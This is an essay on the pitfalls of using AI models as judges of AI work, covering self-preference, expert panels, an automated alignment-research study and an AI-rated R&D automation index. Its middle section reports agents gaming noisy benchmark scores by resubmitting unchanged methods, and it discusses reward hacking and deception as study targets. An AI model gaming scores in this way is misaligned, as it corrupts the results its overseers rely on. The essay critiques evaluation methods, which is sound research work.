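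Planted errors are particularly useful for detecting self-preference. A developer can insert the same mistake into a set of answers from the newest version and a set from an older one, then count how often the newest version misses it in each set. If the mistake is equally easy to see in both sets but the newest version misses it more often in its own answers, the quality of those answers can't be the reason.

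Later events can also provide an outside measure, such as whether a forecast comes true, a drug works in the laboratory, or a piece of code runs for a year without repairs. A judge's taste doesn't affect these outcomes. But they arrive slowly, often after the developer has replaced the version being tested, and they exist only for suggestions that somebody acted on. To check the judge's rejections, the developer also has to test some low-rated suggestions. That is expensive, and few laboratories would want to do it.

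Expert panels are quicker and can provide a fixed point of comparison. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a test in which experts compared models' work with that of human professionals, without knowing which was which. The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. Because each model was compared with human professionals, this measure of progress doesn't rely on a new model's judgment of its predecessors. The choice of tasks still affects the result, and the models did best on well-defined projects whose whole context fitted in a prompt.

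Experts are expensive, so researchers often use a model from another company as the judge instead. Gary King and Steven Worthington used both kinds of judge in a study of peer review. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they had Claude Opus write a review to match each of 134 human reviews of academic papers. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

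If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 verdicts. The editors therefore agreed with GPT-5.5 about which reviews were generally better, but the evidence on whether GPT-5.5 overrated the AI reviews rests on only four votes. Both kinds of judge used the same criteria, so any bias in the criteria would have affected both. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave argues that the study is interesting but doesn't substantiate its headline claims. He relied partly on a review of the study by Claude Opus 5.5, which he says confirmed his own reading.

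An unrelated judge removes favouritism towards a particular model but not errors that models share. For a developer with little money, a reasonable compromise is to use two or three unrelated judges on every pair and experts only on the pairs where these judges disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree. The random sample is needed because the shared errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

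### Automated researchers and hidden benchmarks

Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers follow much of this procedure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

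Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent wrote a description of its method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The system froze each description before the agent saw any results, so the agent couldn't change it to fit the score.

The score on a benchmark was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

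closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6, reaching 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't score well by improving on just one. The system also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance on knowledge, maths or instruction-following.

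The winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, with deception at 82%. As Chen and colleagues point out, these are apparent gains because the winner was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

Some agents noticed the noise and tried to exploit it. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Rescoring the top methods on new questions would remove the incentive. Claude Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code and confirmed the cases of cheating, so the count might miss any trick that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

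Each problem had one benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, which is good evidence that the gains weren't only luck or overfitting. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalise.

It is harder to establish how much of the improvement is lost on the hidden benchmarks. The main results show hidden scores as bars in each benchmark's own units, not as shares of the gap closed, so they show that improvement carried over but not how much. As an invented example, suppose a method closes 82% of the gap on the benchmarks it optimised and raises the hidden score from 0.4 to 0.7. If the maximum score is 1.0, it has closed 50% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, which is 32 percentage points less. That difference might not all be overfitting, since the hidden benchmark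 could be harder to improve. Scoring a few randomly chosen methods on both would show how large the difference is when methods aren't selected for their scores.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to pick which of the leading methods to test further, so they treat it as a validation set for that choice and use Petri as the final test. Petri is an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another scores the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem and length of conversation. The gains on the hidden benchmark also persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger, though the researchers had already used that benchmark to help choose the methods.

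Another experiment used the Petri audit to select solutions instead of testing them afterward. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is an apparent gain, because Sonnet 5 selected the solution by its score on that same audit. A different audit would have to confirm that the trained checkpoint is as close to the released model as it looks.

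Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans worked on. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could try again all day, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Comparing humans and agents at an equal number of attempts would be the human equivalent of best-of-N.

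Confirming some of the study's results would also require repeating whole searches. When the agents could no longer read each other's results, the score for sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each figure came from one run, and Chen and colleagues call the result only suggestive. Scoring the final models more often wouldn't have helped, because it wouldn't reduce the chance variation between searches.

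### Claude as a rater of Claude's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Its main judge is also a Claude model. By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured how much of its internal AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge assigned it a level of automation, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task from a high-level instruction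 and people only supervise.

A separate judge may catch careless mistakes in the investigation, but not errors that both models make. The method's description doesn't include a comparison with human ratings. The error could go in either direction. A Claude judge might credit Claude with decisions that a person made. Work records could also mislead any judge, because an agent logs each of its actions, while a researcher's thinking in the shower isn't recorded.

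A constant bias in the judge does not cancel out in a comparison of February with August, because the index counts tasks that reach a threshold. Suppose a lenient judge promotes half of the tasks that fall just short of AL4. If 1% of the work fell just short in February and 20% did in August, the same leniency would add half a percentage point to the February figure and ten percentage points to the August figure. Leniency probably doesn't explain all of the large rise, but the size of the rise depends on where the judge sets the threshold.

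To check the ratings, Anthropic could have the people who did the work rate a random sample of categories without seeing Claude's levels, and have an unrelated model and an older Claude rate the same sample. The records could also refer to Claude and its colleagues by neutral labels, so that the judge would have to work out who led a task from what each did. The sample would have to be large, because if the finest categories counted equally, a sample of 100 would give a share of 26% only to within about nine percentage points.

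Human ratings can also be unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey about model use. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the detail and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers. Asking staff to name who led a particular task last week should work better than asking them how much faster AI makes them.

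Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, partly so they can monitor measurements like this one. An evaluator with that access could supply the missing row of the judge-by-candidate table. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates one difficulty. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know that an outsider examined the evidence, but they can't check the interpretation themselves.

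Self-preference is easier to report without revealing secrets. Developers usually publish a system card describing how they tested a new model. If models from the same family graded any of the tests, the card could include the new model's win rate as judged by itself, its predecessor, an unrelated model and a human panel, along with the number of independent comparisons. It is not enough to report that the grader agrees with people 85% of the time, because the disagreements could all favour the new version. The grader would then give the new version a 65% win rate even if people had no overall preference between the two versions.
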